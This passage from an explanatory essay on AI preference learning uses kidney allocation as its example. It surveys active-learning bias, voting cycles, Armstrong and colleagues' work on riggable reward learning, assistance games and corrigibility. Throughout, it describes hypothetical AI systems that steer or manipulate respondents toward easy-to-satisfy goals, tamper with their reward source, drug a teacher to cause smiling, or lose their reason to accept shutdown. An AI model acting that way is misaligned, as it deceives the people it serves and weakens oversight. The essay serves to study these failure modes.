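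A developer should give priority to someone's later answers if that person has reconsidered and now believes that waiting time matters more, but those answers may be worse if the person was tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone do not show which has happened.

These studies measured changes over days, whereas an active learner may finish in one sitting. People can also change their minds that quickly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, during which four changed their opinions.

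### True answers to unrepresentative questions

An active learner deliberately collects an unrepresentative sample. It may ask mostly about close calls or extreme contrasts, although the hospital's real decisions include many ordinary cases. This does no harm if the learner's model is right, because a correct rule learned from unusual patients also applies to ordinary ones. If the model is wrong, it can only approximate the person's values, and the choice of questions determines which cases it approximates well.

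Suppose a respondent values each of the first 10 years of life gained as much as one year of waiting, and years beyond 10 not at all. The learner assumes every year counts equally. Under that assumption, large contrasts give the most precise estimate, so the learner compares patients who would gain 20 years with patients who would gain none. It finds that 10 extra years of waiting balance the 20 years of life, and concludes that a year of life is worth half a year of waiting.

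The hospital then has to choose between a patient who would gain eight years and one who would gain two but has waited four years longer. The respondent would pick the first patient, because six extra years outweigh four years of waiting. The learner counts those six years as only three and picks the second, even though every answer it received was honest and free of error. If most of the hospital's patients would gain less than 10 years, random questions about them would have produced a better estimate for most real decisions.

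Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using simulated people who accepted or refused gambles, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner assumed that people weigh each outcome by its probability, as classical decision theory prescribes. When the simulated people did so, selecting gambles by information gain was faster than drawing them at random, and both methods ended up equally accurate.

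The researchers then simulated people who followed prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. Across 100 questions, choosing questions by information gain led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. The bias tended to be larger when the learner's model was further from the truth. Setting the learner to expect noisier answers reduced the bias, but a learner that gives each answer less weight needs more answers to reach a firm conclusion.

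This result is worse for active learning than the one in the kidney simulations, where a badly wrong model mostly cancelled the advantage of selection. Different measures may explain part of the gap. Sloman and colleagues scored the probabilities the learner assigned to each choice, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, while the kidney simulations were scored only on correct predictions.

Real moral preferences often have structure that a simple weighted total misses. Half of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or treated a feature's value in some other non-linear way. But Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that a weighted total can still predict choices fairly well. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall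 results of different heart-allocation policies, such as survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Their active method needed about 40 questions per person. In simulations with the same number of features, random questioning had not reached the target accuracy after 250 questions.

The researchers then asked each person 10 random questions and compared the answers with the predictions of that person's model. The models were right 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call". For the 13 people who had also explained their choices in writing, the weighted totals predicted 82.3% of the answers, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. Some of the errors may come from people's inconsistency. The study gives good evidence that active learning can work with real people on a value-laden question, although the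 sample was small and excluded everyone who gave up partway through.

### Correcting the sample with weights

If a system knows how likely it was to select each question, it can correct for the selection by giving more weight to answers to questions it was unlikely to select. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose a hospital has 100 possible comparisons, of which 80 are clear and 20 are close calls. The system asks about 5 of the clear ones and 15 of the close ones. Its model mispredicts 10% of clear comparisons and 40% of close ones, so its true error rate over all 100 is 16%. Among the 20 questions it asked, the expected error rate is 32.5%, because close calls make up 75% of those questions but only 20% of all comparisons.

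If the system picked at random within each group, each clear comparison had a 1 in 16 chance of selection, so its answer should count 16 times. Each close call had a 3 in 4 chance, so its answer should count 1.33 times. The expected number of weighted errors is then 5 × 16 × 0.1 = 8 for the clear comparisons and 15 × 1.33 × 0.4 = 8 for the close calls. The total is 16 errors per 100 comparisons, which is the true error rate. The same weights can be used in training, so that clear comparisons and close calls count in the proportions in which they really occur.

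The calculation is harder when a system picks one question at a time, because the chances change after every answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a weight for this case:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here N is the number of possible questions, M is the number the system will ask, m is the question's position in the sequence, and q is the probability that the system would pick that question at that point. If the system picks at random, every weight is 1. If it asks 20 of 100 questions and was five times as likely to pick the first one as random selection would have been, the answer to that question gets a weight of 0.35. If it was a fifth as likely, the answer gets a weight of 4.23.

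The correction works fully only if every remaining question has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the question with the highest information gain gives the others no chance, and weighting cannot correct for answers the system could never have collected. As a simple solution, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a question at random a small fraction of the time.

In their experiments, the weights clearly improved simple linear models but made neural networks slightly worse. A large network fits its training data too closely, so its errors on that data look smaller than they really are. Selecting difficult questions makes the errors look larger. These two biases partly cancel out, so removing only one can make the model worse. The weights therefore suit a hospital fitting a simple model with a few features better than a developer training a large reward model, though both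 can use them to measure a finished model's accuracy.

Importance weights also cannot supply missing information when a developer switches to a different kind of model. In the example of the respondent who ignored years beyond 10, the learner had asked only about gains of 0 and 20 years. If the hospital later adopted a model that allowed for thresholds, it could not tell from the old answers where the threshold was.

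Data often stay in use longer than the model that selected them. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained one type of language-processing network on examples that other types had selected, and it performed worse than when trained on random examples. The problem may be smaller when the models are alike. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that data selected by one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, generally transfer reasonably well to another, though transfer failed in some cases.

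### Values that no question mentions

Some values remain hidden however well the system chooses. Suppose a respondent believes that people who once donated a kidney should have priority if they later need one, but the hospital's system describes patients only by dependents, waiting time, work and years of life gained. Under the weighted-total model, the difference between two patients is

u(A) − u(B) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

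where each w is the weight of one feature. The questions never mention past donation, so the respondent sees no difference between the patients in that respect, and its term is zero whatever its weight. A respondent who cares deeply about past donation gives the same answers as one who does not care at all. The information gain about this weight is zero for every question the system can ask, and asking more questions does not help.

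The system cannot detect the gap. Its uncertainty about the four listed features can fall almost to zero, and if it is set to stop when no question is informative enough, it will then end the session.

Respondents may also fill in missing details. Someone might assume that a patient who would gain 30 years is young, and choose that patient out of concern for the young. The system would then attribute the choice to the years gained. In the kidney interviews, six of the 20 people were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decisions.

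Respondents can express only how they value the objectives that designers have listed. Zilberstein and colleagues chose six objectives for heart allocation with help from clinical experts and earlier research. Participants could show through their choices how much each objective mattered to them, but they could not add others.

Omitting an objective becomes more serious when a system optimizes for the values it has learned. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy on their participants' average weights. Participants had given the distance a heart travels a weight of only 0.04 out of 1. In a simulation based on real transplant records, the new policy did better than the current US policy on the other five objectives but increased the average distance from 610 to 731 miles. The participants' answers supported that trade-off, but an objective missing from the list gets a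 weight of zero even if participants care about it a lot, so the policy can do arbitrarily badly on it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a setting where the things people value compete for resources. It proves that if a system optimizes a measure that omits some of these things, and eventually settles on an outcome, each omitted one ends up at its lowest possible level. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems whose objectives include everything people value, and finds conditions under which the outcome a system ranks highest is still the one people rank lowest.

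### When the order of questions decides for a group

Questions can also mislead when every respondent has stable preferences and answers truthfully. Suppose three people have to choose a rule for allocating kidneys. Rule A favours patients who have waited longest, B favours those who would gain the most years of life, and C favours those with the most dependents. Their rankings are:

- Person 1: A > B > C
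- Person 2: B > C > A
- Person 3: C > A > B

Two of the three people prefer rule A to rule B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle in majority preferences is known as Condorcet's paradox. The group has no favourite rule, but a questioner that compares two rules and then compares the winner with the third will always report one.

| First question | Majority picks | Second question | Winner | Question never asked |
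|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | A or C? | C | B or C? (majority prefers B) |
| B or C? | B | A or B? | A | A or C? (majority prefers C) |
| A or C? | C | B or C? | B | A or B? (majority prefers A) |

The rule left out of the first question always wins, even though it would have lost the one comparison that is never made. An efficient learner has a reason to skip that comparison if it models the group as one person with a single utility function and assumes error-free answers. Under those assumptions, A beating B and C beating A implies that C beats B, so asking about B and C has an information gain of zero. The learner therefore never detects that the group's preferences form a cycle.

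With more options, the order of questions can lead to a result that everyone likes less than another option. Suppose there is also a rule D, a clumsier version of B that all three people rank directly below B. If the questioner first asks people to compare A and B, A wins. C then beats A, and D beats C. The group ends up with D, although all three people prefer B.

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that such results are the normal case when a policy has two or more dimensions, such as the weights given to waiting time and years of life. He assumed that each person has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Unless one policy would beat every other policy in a head-to-head majority vote, some sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Whoever controls the sequence can therefore bring about any result, including one far from what anyone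 wants. Doing this deliberately requires knowing people's preferences, and a preference-learning system acquires that knowledge as it asks questions. A system that isn't trying to steer the result still has to ask its questions in some order, and that order can decide the outcome.

Reward models for language models also depend on which options appear together, although they do not eliminate options one by one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the training does this implicitly whenever it combines the preferences of people whose differences the learner cannot observe.

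If the system compares A, B and C equally often, each gets a Borda score of one half, correctly showing a tie. Adding D breaks the tie, even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. B now scores 0.67, because everyone prefers it to D, while A scores 0.56, C scores 0.44 and D scores 0.33. If D had instead been a clumsier version of A that everyone ranked directly below A, A would have won. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many such near-duplicates, since they can express the same answer in many ways.

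How a system pairs options also matters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average benefit people get from a trained model with the best average they could have had. With RLHF, the shortfall can grow without limit if the choice of one option in a pair depends on the other, as it usually does in active learning. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model directly on pairwise preferences, without first reducing them to a score for each answer. Its guarantee on the shortfall holds regardless of how the system samples the pairs.

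## When the system benefits from one answer over another

The distortions in the last section arose even though the system gained nothing from any particular answer, but some systems do gain. Suppose the hospital grades its system on how well its ranking of patients satisfies the values it has learned. If respondents care mostly about waiting time, the system can satisfy them almost perfectly by ranking patients by the date they joined the waiting list. If they care mostly about years of life gained, it has to predict how long each patient will live with a new kidney, and it will often be wrong. The system therefore gets a better grade if respondents say that waiting time matters most, so it has an incentive to ask questions that make them think about fairness in queues.

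*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyses this incentive in systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Designers often keep learning and pursuing the goal separate, for example by collecting all the answers before they train the system to act on them. When the two stages overlap, the system's actions can affect the answers that determine its score.

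### A child asks a parent about careers

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent, gets a definite answer and adopts it as a goal. Succeeding is easier in banking, so the child will earn a reward of 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen the career by choosing the parent, even though the question looks like a request for advice.

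The incentive comes from the way the system values its options. For each way of acting, it calculates

Value = Σ_h P(h | way of acting) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

Here h is a possible history (everything the system does and observes), and R is a possible reward function. P(R | h) is the probability that the system ends up with R as its goal after that history, and R(h) is the score that R gives that history. The system can raise the total by getting better at achieving a goal, or by making it more likely to end up with a goal that is easy to score highly on.

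A small change in a system's abilities can create this incentive. Armstrong's forum post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can send only one fixed message asking for the password, it has to find out who knows the password. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then admit them. The "wireheading" in the title means obtaining reward by tampering with the source of the reward. A system that writes its own questions is just as free to choose what it tells people.

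### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule out such behaviour to different degrees. The stronger is that the learning process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on facts the system's actions cannot change. In the example, these facts are what each parent would say. Let μ stand for one complete set of facts and ξ for the probabilities the system assigns to the possible sets before it acts. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule η, leading from facts to goals, such that for every complete history

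P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history appears on the right side of the equation only in P(μ | h, ξ), the system's beliefs about the facts. The system's actions can therefore change how much it finds out, but not which goal the facts make correct.

The weaker property is that the process is unriggable, which means that the system cannot shift the goal it will end up with on average. Let π stand for the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and e(h) for the average of the possible goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history h_m,

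Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable.

The child's rule is always to adopt the answer, but the process can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs about the parents | Average goal after asking the mother | Average goal after asking the father | Learning process |
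|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one gives the same answer. If all four combinations of their answers are equally likely, they disagree half the time, and in those cases the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career. The child cannot exploit this without knowing which parent favours banking, so the process is unriggable.

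The child's rule is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The correct goal is banking if the mother's answer is always right, and medicine if the father's always is. The child's rule treats both answers as right, so no fixed rule from facts to goals can reproduce it.

If the child could first find out what each parent would say, the process would become riggable. An active learner is in a similar position because it learns to predict respondents' answers as it chooses its questions.

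### No expected shift from asking

In an unriggable process, the average goal forms a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. For any action a, including any question,

E[e(next history) | h_m, a] = e(h_m)

Asking a question can change the system's estimate a great deal, but the expected change before asking is zero.

For example, suppose the hospital's system assigns a 60% probability to a respondent caring most about waiting time. A fair question might be equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%, so the expected probability is still 60%. Now suppose the system words the question so that 90% of answers favour waiting time, but interprets the answers as before. The expected probability becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The system could predict this rise of 16 percentage points before asking, so the rise does not come from anything it learned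 about the respondent.

The martingale condition does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system reverses the rule.

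Impatience can have a similar effect. *Rigged reward learning*, another of Armstrong's forum posts, describes a domestic robot waiting for someone to come home in an hour and choose whether it should tidy or cook, with each choice equally likely. The robot can gain an hour of work by setting its own goal switch at random now. The odds of each goal stay the same, but the person no longer gets to choose.

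Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, provided they include enough possible environments. However, the constructed goals can be strange. In the example with four equally likely combinations, the goal when both parents say "banker" becomes 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

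### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on simulated agents in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker goal, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal. Every move subtracts 0.1 under both goals.

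The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each goal a weight of one half. A second agent, the counterfactual agent, always treats the mother's answer as correct, including when it can work out the answer without visiting her. The researchers took the mother's answer as the true goal and measured both agents against it. They trained each agent 1,000 times by trial and error.

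| What the agent believes at the start | Standard agent's score by its own reckoning | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

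In the first case, the standard agent asks a needless question. It already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it can't adopt the banker goal until it hears her say so. It takes five moves to visit her and collect the money, for a score of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9.

In the second case, the standard agent asks neither parent, because asking either one would commit it to the doctor goal, which is worth little. Without asking, it keeps half its weight on the banker goal and can take the money for a nominal score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The true goal gives no reward for money, so the agent's true score is −0.1.

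A rule that sounds careful can also encourage a system not to ask. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the gridworld paper, Armstrong describes a system that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and finds death easier to provide. Two guards know the answer, but one lies. The system's rule is to adopt the truthful guard's answer once it is sure which guard that is. If it is nearly sure that the truthful guard will say "cake", it can avoid confirming which guard is truthful and so never have to adopt that answer.

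In the third case, the standard agent asks the more convenient parent. The father is closer, so visiting him and then collecting the money or stethoscope takes three moves instead of five. The agent expects to score 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half, an average of 5.2. But when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, so its true average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. The agent asks the wrong person to save effort, not to get a particular answer, and its own estimate of 5.2 does not reflect the mistake. A hospital system could make the same mistake if surgeons were easier to reach than patients and its rule treated both groups' answers as equally authoritative.

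### Choosing an action that is worse for every goal

A system with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse for every goal it could adopt. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career results. Under the banker goal, asking the father would give 10 points and asking the mother 9. Under the doctor goal, asking the father would give 1 and asking the mother 0. Asking the father is better under both goals. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it compares 9 points for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

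Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal system with an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that for every riggable process, the goals can be relabelled so that an optimal system does it. Relabelling keeps the learning process the same but changes what each goal rewards.

The proof starts from a point where two actions lead to different average goals. In the simplest case, action X makes the system adopt goal 1, and action Y makes it adopt goal 2. The relabelled goals could then give these rewards:

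| | Reward after action X | Reward after action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Goal 2 | −1 | 0 |

Both goals give one more point for action Y than for action X. But the system adopts goal 1 and scores 1 if it takes X, and adopts goal 2 and scores 0 if it takes Y, so it takes X. The theorem shows that the learning process itself does not prevent a riggable system from sacrificing reward in this way. Some riggable systems may not do so in practice, because their actual goals may not fit this pattern.

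Armstrong described the same problem in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. The discussion there traces it to the difference between a fact that the system discovers and a person's reply, which the system can influence through its actions.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If a system must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what that function is. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the system on, writing its own function is useless, as in the first case.

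The general method is to choose a default policy π and use the goal that would have resulted from following it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

For each set of facts μ, the designer considers the histories that the default policy would have produced and the goals the system would have learned from them. The system's real actions do not appear in the formula. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent used her answer.

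A hospital could use a fixed questionnaire as its default. The system would then try to satisfy the values that respondents would have expressed in that questionnaire, whatever questions the system actually asked. If the hospital collected those answers before it switched the system on, the system could not influence them, just as it could not influence the message from an hour ago.

This remedy requires designers to choose a default in advance, and the default can determine the result. If the gridworld's default had been to visit the father, his answer would have become the true goal. A questionnaire can also contain leading questions. The counterfactual method prevents the system from exploiting them, but it does not remove their effect on the answers.

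Designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply the definitions, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave unsolved. They warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a serious drawback because developers often want to correct a system after seeing what it does. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

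They also describe an algebraic alternative that adds a compensating reward after each action to cancel any expected shift in the goal. This makes a process unriggable, but it can produce combinations of goals that nobody asked for, such as 1.5 times one goal minus half of another.

A system can have an incentive to manipulate people even when it cannot influence its own goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a system with the permanent goal of making its teacher smile. The goal is uninfluenceable because nothing the system does can change it, but the system has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, a hospital system with the fixed goal of maximising respondents' agreement with its rankings could gain by changing their opinions.

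*Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* addresses this type of incentive more generally. Designers identify a delicate part of the world that the system should have no reason to control, here perhaps the respondents' opinions. They then train the system only on the effects its actions have on reward without passing through that part. The method covers several earlier proposals, including work on learning goals online, but it too depends on assumptions about how actions lead to rewards.

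### Scoring the system on the person's actual values

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to infer it from what the person does. Researchers also call this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that the framework removes the incentive to deceive, because the system's score depends on the person's true goal and not on their feedback.

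In a variation on the career example, banking and medicine are equally likely to be right for the child. The right career is worth 10 if it is banking and 1 if it is medicine, and the wrong career is worth nothing. An AI adviser can ask a fair question, which always reveals the right career, or a leading question, which the child always answers with "banker".

If the adviser's score depends on the goal it learns, the fair question is worth (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 on average, and the leading question is worth 10. If its score depends on what is actually right for the child, the fair question is still worth 5.5. The leading question provides no information about what is right, so after asking it the adviser can do no better than recommend banking and be right half the time, for an average of 5. It therefore asks the fair question.

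In an exchange with Armstrong in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general argument that an optimal system in an assistance game cannot expect to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. The game has a true goal from the start, and the system updates its beliefs about that goal by Bayes' rule. Bayesian updating satisfies the martingale condition, which means that the system's current beliefs already equal the average of what it expects to believe later. Shah limited this claim to rigging relative to the system's own starting beliefs and did not argue that assistance games are automatically safe.

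A system that seeks the best outcome for a person may even have a reason to ask questions when it expects an unfavourable answer. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, studied an assistant that suggests changes to a design, such as a piece of code. Its score depends on how much the user values the final design. The user accepts a suggestion with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ g(d))))

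ΔV is the improvement in the design, d is the size of the change, and g(d) is the effort of checking it. The parameter ρ measures how much that effort discourages the user, and κ measures how consistently the user responds to the balance of benefit and effort.

In one example from Zhu and colleagues, ΔV = d, g(d) = d², κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the assistant learns most about ρ by suggesting a change of size about 3, which the user would accept only about 17% of the time. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the user will probably reject the suggestion that reveals most about ρ. In simulations where the effort of checking was the main obstacle, an assistant that planned for what it could learn did better than both one that ignored this effort and one that did not plan ahead.

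Laidlaw and colleagues showed that assistance games can also work with real people. They trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft. The player could see the target house, but the assistant had to infer it from what the player built. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets. With a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80% and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real players, they also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

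These results are encouraging for tasks with a definite target. During training, the researchers knew the target house and could score every block the assistant placed. With moral views, a developer can score the system this way only on simulated people. For real people, the system has to estimate its score from their answers.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistance game depends on its response model, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with an inaccurate model of people may do poorly with real users. For example, Zhu and colleagues' assistant assumes that people tend to reject changes that are hard to check. If a busy user approved such changes without reading them, the assistant would treat the approvals as evidence that the user valued the changes highly.

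Researchers disagree about whether a wrong model would make a system manipulate people deliberately. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that a system that assumes people are perfectly rational could make someone confirm whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, then treat the confirmation as true. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." He reasoned that a system that knows it can influence the answer will give the answer less weight, while a system that doesn't know this has no reason to try.

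The career adviser shows what this disagreement depends on:

| The adviser's score and its model of the child | Expected score from the fair question | Expected score from the leading question | True value of the leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score depends on the goal it learns | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Score depends on actual values, and the model is correct | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score depends on actual values, but the adviser thinks the leading question is fair | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
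| The adviser predicts answers correctly but interprets all of them as true | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |

Christiano's argument covers an adviser that wrongly treats the leading question as fair. This adviser has no reason to prefer or avoid that question, so it would choose it if it were slightly quicker to ask. An adviser does have an incentive to manipulate if it uses one model to predict answers accurately and another to interpret them naively. In the same discussion, a commenter called jessicata suggested that Armstrong's argument relied on this combination and objected that nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values.

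RLHF has a similar structure. A language model can become very good at predicting what people will say, but the reward model interprets their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which has no term for the question's wording. A system that used both to plan its questions would have the incentive in the last row of the table. Training can also reward steering without any planning, as the next section explains.

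Armstrong disagreed with jessicata's interpretation, replying that the two models need not contradict each other. A system can assume that people always act on their true preferences and still explain everything it predicts they will do, if it attributes odd enough preferences to them. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* imagines a system that learns how a person responds to offers of heroin. The person refuses heroin when asked in the normal way, but says yes to more after receiving some. Some wordings of the question reverse either answer. If the system must assume that people know their own values and report them correctly, it has to find values that fit all these answers. One solution is that the person wants heroin if somebody gives it to them before asking. The system could then give the person heroin and count this as satisfying their preferences,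 without breaking Bayes' rule.

The same could happen with milder questions. Suppose respondents favour waiting time when a question mentions fairness, and years of life when it mentions saving lives. A system that assumes both answers are correct could conclude that people want the hospital to favour waiting time whenever somebody has mentioned fairness. It could then easily satisfy them by mentioning fairness and favouring waiting time.

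Shah agreed that assuming people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe", but considered this a problem with the system's assumptions rather than rigging. The distinction matters mathematically because the martingale condition still holds, but it gives respondents little protection because the system can still get the answers that benefit it.

A better model of human error would help, but data alone may not supply one. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, concludes that a system cannot work out both a person's values and their biases from behaviour alone if it considers every possible combination of the two. Someone who chooses the patient with the longer wait may value fairness, or may value years of life and be easily swayed by talk of queues, so designers have to add assumptions about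 which influences count as errors.

Mistakes in these assumptions can also make a system less likely to accept correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers systems that learn values and receive an order to shut down. Such a system has a reason to obey if the order provides information about which actions are good. Carey constructed cases where a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removed that reason. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* concludes more generally that a proof that a system will accept correction is only as reliable as its assumptions.

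Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine when a system will leave a decision to a person. In their model, the system can act, do nothing, or defer to someone who may approve its plan or switch it off. They prove that the system always remains under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the system remains under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than making a single confident estimate.

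Benavoli and colleagues also show that forced choices can make a reasonable person look irrational. Someone may find two kidney patients incomparable because one has waited longer and the other would live longer. If the system demands a choice, this person may pick different patients on different days. The system will interpret the reversals as mistakes, which can weaken its reason to defer to the person. They conclude that systems need to allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equal.

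### When asking changes the values

Assistance games also assume that the person has a goal for the system to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a mathematical guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also includes a proof that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in computer science.

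The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. Constructed preferences also depend on earlier rounds, because people form them while they answer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover them, although the limits may not apply either, because no adversary chooses them. The assistant in this model also sees the true reward after every round, which a questioner learning someone's moral views does not.

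Commenters on *Uninfluenceable agents*, another of Armstrong's posts, disagreed about whether such a goal exists at the start. One described the view that people construct their deepest values through reflection, so a system that treats those values as existing facts will learn the wrong ones. Another replied that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, even if the person cannot state them yet. Armstrong considered CIRL unbiased in principle but not in practice.

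An assistance game with a good response model gives the system a reason to ask fairly if the respondent already has a firm view about the two kidney patients. But when the respondent forms a view while answering, even questions that look fair can lead to different goals, and the system again has a reason to prefer the question that leads to the easier goal.

Preventing every change of mind would be a poor solution. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong compares heroin with strawberries. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people would not mind if an AI system gently suggested trying them. They would object if it forced heroin on someone, even though the person ends up wanting more in both cases. Bayes' rule treats the two cases alike, so the designers have to specify which ways of changing someone's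 mind are acceptable.

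## How training can teach a model to ask steering questions

The systems in the last section worked out which answer would benefit them and steered people toward it. Training can produce the same behaviour in a model that makes no such calculation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many questions, receives a reward after each, and becomes more likely to ask the kinds that earned more. If leading questions, whose wording suggests the expected answer, happen to earn more, the model will ask them more often.

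### Rewarding accurate predictions

Suppose the hospital's system asks people, "Should waiting time count for more than years of life gained?" Half say yes and half say no. The system earns a point for each answer it predicts correctly, but it has no other information about these people, so it can do no better than being right half the time. It then tries a leading version, "Isn't it only fair that waiting time should count for more than years of life gained?" Now 80% say yes, whatever they value, so the system can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "yes".

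If answers to the neutral question reflect people's values exactly, each answer provides 1 bit of information about those values. An answer to the leading question provides none, because the uncertainty about it is 0.72 bits whether or not the system already knows the person's values.

If the system asks the leading version with probability p, its average reward is

0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.5 + 0.3p

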